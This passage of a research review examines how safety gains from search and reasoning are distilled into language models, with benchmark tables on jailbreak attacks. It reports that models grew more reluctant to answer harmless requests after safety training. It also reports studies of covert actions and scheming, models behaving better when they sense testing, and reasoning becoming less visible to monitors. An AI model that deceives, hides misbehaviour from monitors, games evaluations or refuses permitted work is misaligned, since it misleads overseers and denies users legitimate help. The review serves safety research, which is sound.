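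Training uses pairs of steps that share the same preceding text. If the model has begun to reason about the film scene, one possible next step might be to plan the dialogue and another might be to check whether the scene would work as instructions. STAIR keeps a pair when the two steps' values are far enough apart and the higher value is high enough. It then applies the DPO loss to the two steps instead of whole answers, with a small imitation term to preserve the format. In the next round, the updated model runs the search on a new set of prompts.

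### Results over three rounds

The main test was StrongReject, a set of harmful requests that Zhang and colleagues disguised with two jailbreak methods. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the best score was 1. Each model answered each request once without search, always choosing the most probable next piece of text. The table also shows how often the models refused the undisguised harmful requests in XSTest.

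| Stage | Llama, jailbreaks | Qwen, jailbreaks | Llama, direct requests refused | Qwen, direct requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.405 | 0.381 | 88.0% | 72.5% |
| Format training | 0.654 | 0.736 | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| Round 1 | 0.696 | 0.761 | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| Round 2 | 0.797 | 0.814 | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Round 3 | 0.880 | 0.849 | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Much of the improvement on jailbreaks came before any search. Format training, in which the models learned from GPT-4o's reasoning, accounts for just over half of Llama's gain and about three quarters of Qwen's. The three rounds of search and training added 0.226 for Llama and 0.113 for Qwen.

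Llama's score rose by 0.042 in the first round, 0.102 in the second and 0.083 in the third. The larger gains in the later rounds may be due to changes in the training prompts as well as to repeated training. The test consists entirely of jailbreaks, and the training data contained no jailbreak prompts in the first round, 1,000 in the second and 2,000 in the third. On direct requests, both models gained the most in the first round, which left little room for further improvement.

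In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues searched all the prompts in a single round and trained Llama on the results. It scored 0.734, compared with 0.880 after three rounds, so seeing the jailbreak prompts doesn't explain the whole gain. Making three times as many passes over the first round's data didn't help either, and gave a score of 0.675, slightly worse than one pass. An ordinary DPO model, trained on 50,000 examples that included 3,000 jailbreak prompts paired with refusals, scored only 0.505.

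Zhang and colleagues conclude that later rounds produce better training data. That is plausible, but each round also resets the reference model in the DPO loss to the latest version, so three rounds can move the model further from its starting point than one can. A moving anchor has a similar effect in BOND. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of better data from the effect of letting the model move further.

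Much also depends on how the model copies the search. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of training the format-trained Llama on the first round's search trees, using the same number of examples each time.

| Training on the same search trees | Jailbreak score |
|---|---|
| None (format-trained model) | 0.654 |
| Imitation of full answers | 0.622 |
| DPO on full answers | 0.666 |
| DPO on steps | 0.696 |

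The trees contained useful information, since the model could learn from them through DPO, but imitation transferred none of it and left the model slightly worse against jailbreaks. The differences are small enough that repeating the experiment might change them. Still, a developer who had tried only imitation would have concluded that the model could learn nothing from this search.

Some of the added safety came from a general reluctance to answer. STAIR's own XSTest figures cover only the benchmark's harmful requests, but *ARMOR* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also tested the Qwen version on the harmless ones. The model complied with 86% of these after format training but only 72% after the three rounds, so the share it refused doubled. It also became more resistant to attack. *ARMOR* used two methods that keep rewriting a jailbreak in response to the model's answers, and their average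 success rate fell from 57% to 40% over the same three rounds. STAIR also reports that the models became more useful on everyday prompts. Llama's win rate against GPT-4 on a general chat test rose from 31% to 39%.

### What search still adds after training

After the third round, Zhang and colleagues trained a process reward model on 70,000 pairs drawn from the search trees and used it to guide a beam search with the final Llama model. The jailbreak score rose from 0.880 to 0.939, so search still added about 0.06 after three rounds of training, closing about half of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Best-of-N brought a similar improvement.

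Search could therefore still improve this model after three rounds. The paper reports no search results for the original or format-trained model, so nobody can calculate how much of the original search's benefit those rounds moved into the weights.

The format-trained Llama's score with search is missing, but it cannot exceed 1, so the three rounds retained at least (0.880 − 0.654) / (1 − 0.654), or 65%, of the gain from search. The same calculation for the first round alone gives a minimum of 12%, which is too low to tell us much. The later beam search cannot replace the missing score, because it used a different model and a trained scorer instead of the model's own ratings.

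*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) also found that selection still helps a distilled model. It studied student models that had learned safety reasoning from a teacher. A form of best-of-N that filters out answers resembling the student's original behaviour made the students safer on three benchmarks. It helped both after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. According to the paper, selection helps because training leaves some of the base model's unsafe tendencies in place, so a student often behaves less safely than it could.

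A benchmark that checks one answer per request can miss such tendencies. STAIR's final Llama model scored a perfect 1.000 on StrongReject requests without jailbreaks, but it answered each request only once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled other models 10,000 times on each of 313 such requests. It found harmful answers to 6 to 60 times as many requests as checking only the single most probable answer did, and the models' safety ranking sometimes changed. A perfect score on single answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has no harmful answers left for search to remove.

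### Searching for intentions, recoveries and attacks

ARMOR gives its scorer much more information than STAIR does. Zhao and colleagues built many of their training prompts by taking a known harmful request and disguising it with a known strategy, such as role play. They then trained Qwen2.5 7B to reason in three steps, identifying the strategy, recovering the real request and checking that request against a safety policy. Because the correct strategy and request are known, GPT-4o can mark each step against them.

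The search samples four versions of a step, scores them, and continues only from the best and the worst until it reaches final answers. After one round, Zhao and colleagues trained on 3,000 pairs of steps with DPO. Across eight safety benchmarks, ARMOR complied with an average of 0.2% of harmful requests, compared with 26.1% for the original Qwen model. The two adaptive attacks succeeded 40% of the time against STAIR and 6% against ARMOR. These figures don't separate the effect of the search from that of the earlier fine-tuning.

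Searching at answer time also improved safety. On a set of prompts chosen because ARMOR found them hardest, safety rose from 74% to 92% with 16 samples. The paper describes running this search with the DPO model but gives the 74% as the score of the version before DPO. If the search used the earlier version, the increase is the gain from search before distillation, but the paper doesn't report the DPO model's score on the same prompts. If the search used the DPO model, the increase combines the effects of training and search. In either case, the results don't show how much of the gain from search survives distillation.

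At run time, ARMOR also depends on a list of jailbreak strategies and a safety policy that the developer puts in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested models with and without this text, measuring how often the models complied with the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak prompt set.

| Compliance with disguised harmful requests | Without the list and policy | With them |
|---|---|---|
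| Original Qwen model | 78.4% | 43.4% |
| ARMOR | 26.3% | 0.3% |

Even without help at run time, the trained model was safer than the original model with help, and adding help removed nearly all of its remaining failures. The Hex and Go networks also gained a lot from training and a lot more from help at run time. The obvious reason for ARMOR's further gain is that its training taught the model to use the list.

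*COMPASS* (2026) extends step-level training to agents that look up information in several stages. It finds the first risky action in each sequence from a tree search and pairs it with a safe replacement. It then trains the agent with fine-tuning, followed by step-level DPO.

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from STAIR's, uses neither a search tree nor separate rounds. A guard model reads the policy's reasoning as it is generated and marks the point where it first turns unsafe. The method cuts the reasoning off there and stores the fragment. Later, the policy continues from the fragment several times. A checker gives each continuation a reward of 1 if the final answer is safe and 0 if it isn't, and reinforcement learning makes the successful continuations more likely. Refusals of harmless requests also get 0. The store discards its oldest fragments as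 new ones arrive, so the policy practises on mistakes it still makes.

The results support the case for fresh data. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model had a safety rate on WildJailbreak of 48.1% before training, 70.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 74.9% after training that started from a fixed set of unsafe fragments, and 91.3% after Self-ReSET. The gap between the last two methods was much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which scored 93.0% with fixed fragments and 94.6% with Self-ReSET. Reluctance was much less of a problem than in STAIR, and the smaller model's compliance with harmless XSTest requests rose from 91.2% to 96.4%. These scores average four answers per prompt without selecting among them, so they don't show how much search would still improve safety after training.

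In *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (Li and Song, 2027), an attacking model uses tree search to find rewordings that get past the current defender, and the defender then trains on these attacks. The defender writes six answers to each attack, and GPT-4 scores them for harmlessness and responsibility. Reinforcement learning favours the higher-scoring answers, with extra weight on safe answers to attacks that took a long search to find. Attacks that still work after an update stay in the training set.

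Over four rounds, the average success rate of three standard attacks on four models fell from 65.1% to 8.8%, with most of the reduction in the first two rounds. With the best competing defence, the rate was 11.9%. Replacing the tree search with random rewording weakened the defender more than any other change Li and Song tried. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only about two percentage points. The success rate averages how often the answer lacks a standard refusal phrase and how often GPT-4o judges it harmful, so a safe answer with no such phrase still counts as half a success.

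The trained defender answers once, without search or a second model. It was trained against weaknesses that a search had exposed, not to copy a search over its own answers, and a stronger search can expose more weaknesses. The attacker from the last round succeeded 17.5% of the time against the defender from the same round, about twice the average success rate of the standard attacks.

### Comparing the run-time method with its distilled copy

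Two studies from 2026 compare a starting model, the same model with a safety procedure at run time, and a distilled version. Neither procedure chooses among several drafts, so the studies measure how well distillation retains other kinds of run-time safety.

Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, start from a guard model that replaces any answer it judges unsafe with a stock refusal. They want to run safe models on phones, where a second model takes up too much memory. They train a *soft prompt*, a sequence of 100 numerical vectors that the system places before the user's words, and leave the model's weights unchanged. They report that the soft prompt recovers the guarded system's safety on harmful prompts from a benchmark outside the training data, with less than 10% extra computation. The model that judged the answers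 was a larger version of the guard that supervised training, so the two may make the same mistakes.

Alfarra and colleagues also prove a limit on how much safety a close copy can lose. For any score between −1 and 1, the average scores of the original system and the copy differ by at most √(2 × KL). If a safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe answer −1, a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats allows a difference of 0.2, or ten extra unsafe answers per hundred. The copy may do far better than this worst case, but a small divergence alone gives little assurance that failures will be rare.

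Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, give figures from which retention can be calculated. Their run-time method puts safety rules in the prompt and has the model reason about them before it answers. They compare this with a model trained once on such reasoning and tested without the rules, and with a model trained for two rounds using their own training method.

In each round of STAR-S, the model reasons with the rules in its context, sometimes starting from a fragment of harmful reasoning that it has to correct. If it fails to refuse a harmful request, it tries again with a hint that the request is harmful. A safety classifier removes the remaining failures. Wu and colleagues then fine-tune the original model on the rest, instead of updating the latest one, so an earlier round's mistakes can persist only through the data. The table gives the average share of safe answers across six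 jailbreak benchmarks, as judged by a different classifier, and the retention calculated from these shares.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.9% | 20.8% |
| Original model with rules in the prompt | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| Trained once, no rules in the prompt | 81.1% | 87.4% |
| Two rounds of STAR-S, no rules in the prompt | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| Retention, trained once | 95% | 106% |
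| Retention, two rounds of STAR-S | 115% | 117% |

The run-time method's gain here exceeds 60 percentage points, so these retention ratios are much more stable than the estimate from Li and colleagues' XSTest scores. Retention can exceed 100% because STAR-S trains on corrected and filtered reasoning, which is better than what the model with rules in its prompt produces in one unfiltered attempt.

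The DeepSeek model that trained once retained 95% of the gain overall, but 81% against an attack that hides requests in encrypted text and code. Overall, it gave unsafe answers to 18.9% of the jailbreaks, about a fifth more than the original model's 15.6% when given the rules.

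## What is lost when the model no longer searches

STAIR, ARMOR and STAR-S all produce models that reason in writing before they answer. With search switched off, these models no longer write extra drafts, but they still do a lot of computation on every request. Their results are good evidence that a model doesn't need the drafts and a scorer, but not that it can do without the written reasoning. Constitutional AI dropped more, because its model learned from the revised answers without the critiques that led to them.

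The drafts in a best-of-8 search don't depend on each other, so a computer can write them in parallel. Reasoning is serial, because each step builds on the one before. A developer who replaces either kind of computation with a direct answer can lose something in three ways. The network may be unable to do in one go what took many steps. The search may have found no good answer to train on, because the base model almost never drafts one. And the developer can no longer switch to a new scorer or a larger search budget on the next request, because the trained weights are fixed.

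### Steps that do not fit in one pass

Most current language models are transformers, which usually send text through the same number of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word), however hard the question is. Written reasoning gets around this limit because each new pass can build on what the model has already written. A model can probably recognize a plain request to hack the neighbour's wifi in one pass. If the user writes the request in a cipher, the model has to decode it first, which may take more steps than one pass allows.

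*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) cites theoretical results that training cannot in general compress serial reasoning into a direct answer. The paper treats best-of-N as a different case because best-of-N computation is parallel.

Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2024) tested the serial case in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. They ran Llama 2 70B with several slow methods that write intermediate text before the answer. They then discarded the intermediate text, kept mainly the answers on which repeated runs agreed, and fine-tuned the same model to give those answers directly. The last column below applies the retention formula to their scores.

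| Task and slow method | Direct answer | Slow method | Distilled, direct answer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words, after rephrasing the question | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 469% |
| Tracking a coin through a series of flips, after rephrasing the question | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 93% |
| Trivia with a misleading hint, after rewriting the prompt without the hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 122% |
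| Agreeing with people on which of two answers is better, after scoring several criteria | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 154% |
| GSM8K grade-school maths, after reasoning step by step | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | −1% |

The trivia task is the closest to safety, since the model has to resist a user who nudges it towards a wrong answer. Distillation kept all of the gain on this task and shortened the model's replies from 147 tokens to 56. On the judging task, which matters to anyone who runs a scorer, the distilled judge agreed with people more often than the slow judge did, while writing four tokens per comparison instead of about 2,100. It also changed its verdict less often when the two answers swapped places (12% of the time, against 30%).

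The 469% figure overstates the result, because the slow method's score comes from single runs, while the training answers came from a majority vote over eight runs. Yu and colleagues also distilled the model's own direct answers with the same filter, and accuracy rose to 69.5%, so more than half of the improvement needed no rephrasing. Visible working may also have contributed to the coin result, since the distilled model's replies still averaged 50 tokens.

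In maths, the distilled model learned nothing that helped on new questions, even though it trained on 7,461 questions and about 57% of the training answers were correct. Taking a majority vote over ten attempts raised the step-by-step model's accuracy from 52.8% to 59.4%, but the distilled model's only from 7.1% to 7.4%.

This was one training recipe on a model from 2023. Yu and colleagues mention another approach that removes the written steps gradually and does much better, though it still falls short of written reasoning. *Boost, Disentangle, and Customize* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on programming, kept the intermediate text. It used tree search to find good lines of thought, then trained models on some examples that went from problem to written thought and others that went from thought to code.

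The Meta results suggest that a safety judgement distils well when the model only has to notice something in the prompt, and badly when it has to work something out first. Most harmful requests on standard benchmarks can probably be recognised without such reasoning, but attackers have a strong incentive to write requests that require it.

### Sharpening, and answers the model almost never drafts

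Huang and colleagues give the most developed theory of how training can absorb a parallel search. In what they call *sharpening*, a model is trained to concentrate its probability on the answers it would itself rate highest. Their proofs use the simplest possible rating, the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer. This rating doesn't measure safety, but it makes the problem precise.

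A model doesn't always give its own most likely answer. Suppose 60% of its drafts for the wifi request open with "Sure" and are split evenly among ten hacking guides, while the other 40% are one identical refusal. The refusal is the most likely single answer, at 40% compared with 6% for each guide. But a model that picks the most probable word at every step (*greedy decoding*) opens with "Sure" and writes a hacking guide.

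A model can easily compute how likely a given answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, or at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no fast general method is known. Suppose, for example, that a model writes random true-or-false values for 100 variables and then checks them against a list of logical conditions. If all the conditions hold, it always ends with "yes". Otherwise it ends with "no" or "wrong", each half the time. An answer that meets the conditions is then twice as likely as one that doesn't, so finding the most likely answer means finding values that meet them. If only one set of values works, a random draft will contain it about once in 10^30 tries.

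Training a model on its own highest-rated drafts is meant to amortize this search. It can't make the worst case easy, because a network that always gave the likeliest answer in a few passes would be a fast method for solving such conditions. The realistic aim is to succeed on most of the prompts the model will see. Huang and colleagues therefore call a model sharpened if, on all but a small share ε of prompts, it gives the best answer with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the best answer is unique, a probability above one half is enough, because greedy decoding will then always find it.

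How much drafting this takes depends on *coverage*, meaning how often the base model already produces the best answer. They measure it with a coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / (base model's probability of the best answer)

If the best answer has a probability of 1/8 on every prompt, C is 8. If that probability falls to one in a million on just one prompt in a thousand, C rises to about 1,008, almost all of it from that one prompt. This is a problem for safety because the rare requests on which a model nearly always misbehaves are the ones a developer most wants the search to fix.

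Imitating best-of-N winners works if the developer draws enough drafts. The proof requires a number of drafts per prompt proportional to C/ε, and a total proportional to C/(δε²), apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the class of models. Halving ε, the share of prompts that fail, therefore takes about four times as many drafts. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling a fixed number of drafts per prompt and checking their likelihoods needs roughly as many, so a better training objective can't make up for a search that never found the good answer. If the developer draws extra drafts only for the prompts that need them, halving the failures takes only about twice as many drafts.

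A safety search usually requires less than this, because any good refusal will do. Huang and colleagues prove versions of their results for nearly best answers, which require much less coverage. Their guarantee for imitation also assumes that the network can represent the best-of-N distribution. The Meta model's maths result shows how badly imitation can fail when a network can't represent what it is supposed to copy.

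Reinforcement learning can relax the need for coverage through *online exploration*. Instead of drafting everything from the base model, the developer samples from the policy as it changes and adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers. The number of drafts needed then depends on the complexity of the model class rather than on the coverage coefficient. In the paper's main example, an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of d features. A learner can work out the weights from ordinary drafts and infer that a combination it has never seen would rate highly. In some cases of this kind, imitation needs exponentially many drafts in d, while exploration needs only polynomially many.

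A model might refuse the wifi request when a user makes it plainly but comply every time it appears in a film scene. Imitation then has no refusal to copy for the film scene, whereas an exploring model could try one if it has learned from other prompts what earns a high rating. The proof requires the best answer to be clearly ahead of the runner-up, and Huang and colleagues call the example stylized. Real language models may not generalize so neatly from one kind of answer to another. Exploration also leads a policy towards answers on which nobody has tested the scorer.

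Huang and colleagues' experiment tests only imitation. They had two small models generate 50 answers per problem, then fine-tuned each model on the answer to which it assigned the highest probability. The table shows the relative gain in accuracy over the base model's greedy answer, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Task | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH (harder maths problems) | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
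| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logical deduction) | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8% ± 0.6 |

Every pair improved, so training did absorb some of the gain from search. But the conditions were favourable, because Huang and colleagues chose pairs on which best-of-N had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each training run. Mistral took about 90% of its training to recover from an initial drop. The table compares the trained model with greedy decoding and not with the search, so it doesn't show how much of the search's gain was retained.

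These models could still reason in writing, which is probably why they gained slightly even on GSM8K, where there was no gain in the Meta experiment. But search can select against that reasoning. When GPT-3.5 drafted answers to the same maths problems, choosing the most likely draft favoured short ones with little or no reasoning, and accuracy fell. A safety scorer that favours brief refusals could have a similar effect.

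### Chess without search

Chess offers a cleaner measurement, because the search is very strong and the results are easy to score. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to distil Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program of its time. They gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken one machine about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. In a game, the transformer rates every legal move once and plays the highest-rated one, without examining the opponent's replies.

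The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it was rated 2299, while the Stockfish search it had learned from was rated 2713. These two ratings are the fairer comparison because both come from games against programs. With a gap of 414 points, Stockfish would score about nine points in ten games against the transformer.

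On 10,000 chess puzzles, the transformer solved 95.4% and its teacher, Stockfish, solved 99.8%, so the transformer failed 23 times as often. Memorization can't explain its success, because barely 1% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Doubling the network from 136 million to 270 million parameters raised the score by less than a percentage point. In a smaller experiment with a fixed number of parameters, adding layers stopped helping at about 16. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation is still out of reach and that more scale may not close the gap.

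Some of the remaining weaknesses come from the network's input, which is the current position without the history of the game. The network therefore can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. Another weakness comes from choosing each move separately. In an overwhelming position, many moves have a predicted winning chance near 100%, and the network can switch between different ways of winning without completing any of them. In one game, a smaller version chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. To get around this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked winning, so the rated player still used some search. A chess master who reviewed the games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may exploit more reliably than people do.

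Better networks have since reduced the need for search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the team behind the program Leela Chess Zero, describes transformers adapted to chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these outperform their own models of similar size while using less computation. In one position, Monroe's network recognized without search that the weaker side had a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent can't break. But search still helps strong networks. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, an earlier Leela network was rated 2418 when it played the move with the highest estimated value and 2858 when it used a tree search. That 440-point gain is much larger than most developers of a distilled model would want to give up.

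### New scorers and larger budgets

Chess also shows how easily a running search can improve. With 50 milliseconds for each legal move, Stockfish spent about 1.5 seconds on an average position. When Ruoss and colleagues let it spend the same 1.5 seconds on the position as a whole, its rating against programs rose from 2713 to 2940 without any training. To pass that improvement on to the transformer, they would have had to re-evaluate the positions and retrain it.

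Similarly, a developer who learns of a new jailbreak can correct the scorer or increase the number of drafts in a running search, and the change takes effect immediately. A distilled model needs another round of training and new checks that nothing else got worse. ARMOR is a partial exception, because its list of jailbreak strategies stays in the prompt, where the developer can edit it.

Turning search back on with the old scorer still helped STAIR's final model. This works only if the distilled model can produce a better answer when given more attempts, which the Meta maths model mostly could not do.

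This loss matters more when attacks change quickly and the developer rarely retrains the model. A company that updates its model every few weeks may accept the delay. The delay is a bigger problem for models with public weights, because their users may never install the next version.

### Reasoning that newer models do not write down

The Meta maths result is no longer much of a guide to what the best models can do without written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models maths problems without letting them write out any steps. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes.

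Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such improvements in the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (a *chain of thought* is a model's written reasoning). Unwritten reasoning improved as the *perplexity* of the base model (the model before any further training) fell. Lower perplexity means better text prediction. Some changes to the network's design also helped. The LessWrong user draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. The post also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, which sends text through the same layers several times. Looping adds serial steps without adding text, so it would directly ease the limit that made the Meta model fail.

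Newer models can therefore probably absorb more of a search or a chain of reasoning than Llama 2 could, including some safety checks that used to need written steps. This is an inference from maths and general capability, since neither AISI's maths test nor the OpenAI study measured how much safety a model keeps after distillation. The results also suggest that much of this ability comes from the base model, so a developer can't count on distillation alone to provide it.

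The more of the search a model absorbs into its weights, the less it leaves to inspect. Best-of-8 leaves eight drafts and their scores, and a reasoning model leaves its written reasoning. If a distilled model declines the wifi request directly, a reviewer can see that it declined but not whether it understood the request or reacted to the word "hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs.

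Keeping the written reasoning may not fully solve this. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. Expert iteration always uses model-generated data and often uses reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore run several rounds of safety training, keep the reasoning in place, and make the model better able to leave things out of it. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies, and a model that can leave something out will not necessarily do so. Still, OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise concludes that several of the properties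 that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that frontier models can carry out computation that their output doesn't show, even without special training. The experiments used artificial tasks, and the paper doesn't claim that a model could hide real misbehavior from a monitor this way. Some developers deliberately move the reasoning out of text and into the network's internal states. Researchers can still examine those states, for instance by training a small classifier on them or a decoder that turns them into words. According to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), it is still unclear whether such tools recover what a monitor would have learned from written reasoning.

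## Whether distilled safety reasoning holds on unfamiliar and adversarial prompts

The argument's fourth premise is that the learned behaviour holds on new prompts, including those written to defeat the training. Training on written reasoning might help, because a model that has learned why it should refuse one request may recognise that the same reason applies to another.

### Training on reasoning about written rules

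*Deliberative alignment* is a training method built on this idea. OpenAI developed it for its o-series reasoning models and announced it in December 2024. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes models that learn the text of written safety rules and reason about the rules before answering. A typical version has four steps:

1. The developer collects harmful and harmless requests and gives each one a category, such as "illicit behaviour" for the wifi request.
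2. A reasoning model sees a request together with the rules for its category. It writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
3. A reward model or safety classifier scores the results, and the developer throws out the bad ones.
4. The developer deletes the rules from the remaining examples and trains a model to produce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone. Reinforcement learning often follows.

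The rules are gone by step 4, so the trained model has to recall from its weights which one applies. But it no longer needs a long rulebook in every prompt, which slows the model down and which it may misapply anyway. STAR-S is a variant of this method, and its models retained all of the gain from putting rules in the prompt. OpenAI's version trains a model on its own reasoning, while many later projects use a strong reasoning model to train a weaker one.

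Deliberative alignment, like STAIR, targets refusals that fail once a jailbreak gets past their first few words. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, call safety training with this weakness *shallow alignment*. If the model first reasons about the request, its refusal should depend more on what the user wants and less on how the reply begins.

### A test on covert actions

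In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, applied the method to *covert actions*, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Under the general rules they wrote, models must not deceive anyone strategically, must report violations, and must refuse and escalate if they cannot comply. OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to reason about these rules before acting. To check whether the behaviour would carry over, different researchers independently built the tests, which covered more than 180 environments.

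According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction in both. The models quoted the rules in their reasoning and applied them to tasks they had not trained on, which is good evidence that a short set of principles can transfer well beyond the tasks used in training. In conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, deception fell less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why the second was smaller.

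The thirtyfold drop in covert actions may have happened partly because the models could tell when they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about evaluation from the models' reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. The models also became more aware of tests after the training, as they do after ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities. Some of the drop may therefore disappear in real use. A model that had only learned to hide its deception better would show the same drop. OpenAI relied on the models' written reasoning to distinguish a real reduction from better hiding, but more recent models put less incriminating information there.

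### Plain requests and disguised ones

In the STAIR paper, Zhang and colleagues reproduced deliberative alignment on two open reasoning models with 8 billion parameters. They had OpenAI's o1-preview draft the safety rules, edited them by hand, then gave each model the rules and asked it to reason about 25,000 safety-related prompts. They fine-tuned on the successful refusals. The table shows scores on StrongReject, where 1 is perfect, and how much of the gap to a perfect score the training closed.

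| Model and kind of request | Before | After | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenO1, plain | 0.684 | 0.903 | 69% |
| OpenO1, attacker adapts to the replies | 0.337 | 0.378 | 6% |
| OpenO1, misleading pretext | 0.352 | 0.440 | 14% |
| DeepSeek, plain | 0.555 | 0.976 | 95% |
| DeepSeek, attacker adapts to the replies | 0.299 | 0.576 | 40% |
| DeepSeek, misleading pretext | 0.359 | 0.590 | 36% |

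The training made the DeepSeek model almost completely safe on plain requests but took it well under half of the way there on disguised ones, so testing only plain requests would overstate the benefit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models reasoned too poorly, that the training data was too simple, or that the missing reinforcement learning stage matters. They were also promoting a rival method and did not have OpenAI's rules or data, so their result is better evidence about simple versions of the recipe than about what OpenAI uses.

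### What remains of the original model

Pathmanathan and Huang investigated why the transfer is incomplete in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. They trained each of six student models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on safety reasoning from each of seven teacher models (1.5 to 70 billion), making 42 combinations. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to filter the examples, provide the reward for reinforcement learning and evaluate the final answers, so its mistakes could affect every result.

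The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer. Some teachers aligned particular students poorly even when both came from the same base model. This teacher-student gap persisted after reinforcement learning. The effect on general ability was more closely related to teacher size. The 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its score on general tests after learning from the smallest teacher.

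The students were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, and for many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single try, more than half of the eight were safe. Even the unsafe answers usually contained some safety reasoning. These students resemble the hypothetical "spread student" from the discussion of forward KL, because training taught them many good answers without removing the bad ones.

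To trace the unsafe answers, the researchers compared each student model with its pre-distillation version. They fed both models the same prompt and answer and measured the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities, averaged over the whole text. The average was lower for unsafe answers, meaning the student's predictions were closer to those of the earlier version. The cosine similarity between the two models' internal activations at the last token separated safe from unsafe answers more clearly. This measure is 1 when the activations point in exactly the same direction, and it was higher for unsafe answers.

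This lets best-of-8 choose the answer with the lowest similarity, without a reward model. The table shows the relative change in attack success compared with a single answer, averaged over the combinations of teacher and student. For example, a 28% reduction would take an attack from 50% success to 36%.

| How the search picks from eight answers | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
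| At random | +2% | 0% | +3% |
| The most confident answer | +46% | +76% | +87% |
| The furthest from the old model by KL | −19% | −17% | −32% |
| The least similar activations | −28% | −31% | −35% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | −22% | −35% | −48% |

The students were more confident in their unsafe answers than in their safe ones (second row), which rules out an easy fix. Picking the least similar activations barely helped ordinary instruction-tuned models, changing attack success by at most 2.3%. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore suspect that the inconsistency is a by-product of adding reasoning to a model that did not have it.

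The selection lowered scores by 7.6% on grade-school maths and by 11.4% on general knowledge. The paper calls these drops minimal. A rule that rejects whatever resembles the old model would be expected to lower scores, since the old model also gave many correct answers. The drops are also a reason for some caution about attributing unsafe answers to the old model. Unsafe answers are associated with similarity to the old model, but any habit that training added would lower that similarity, whether or not it made the answer safer.

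Distillation through deliberative alignment helped more than best-of-8 selection against an attacker that rewrites its prompt over up to eight turns. The attack succeeded on 68% of requests to the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and 18% after deliberative alignment, and the rate stayed at 18% when best-of-8 was added. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, the three rates were 88%, 68% and 66%. Most of the further gain from best-of-8 on fixed prompts did not carry over to this adaptive attack.

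### When copying refusals backfires

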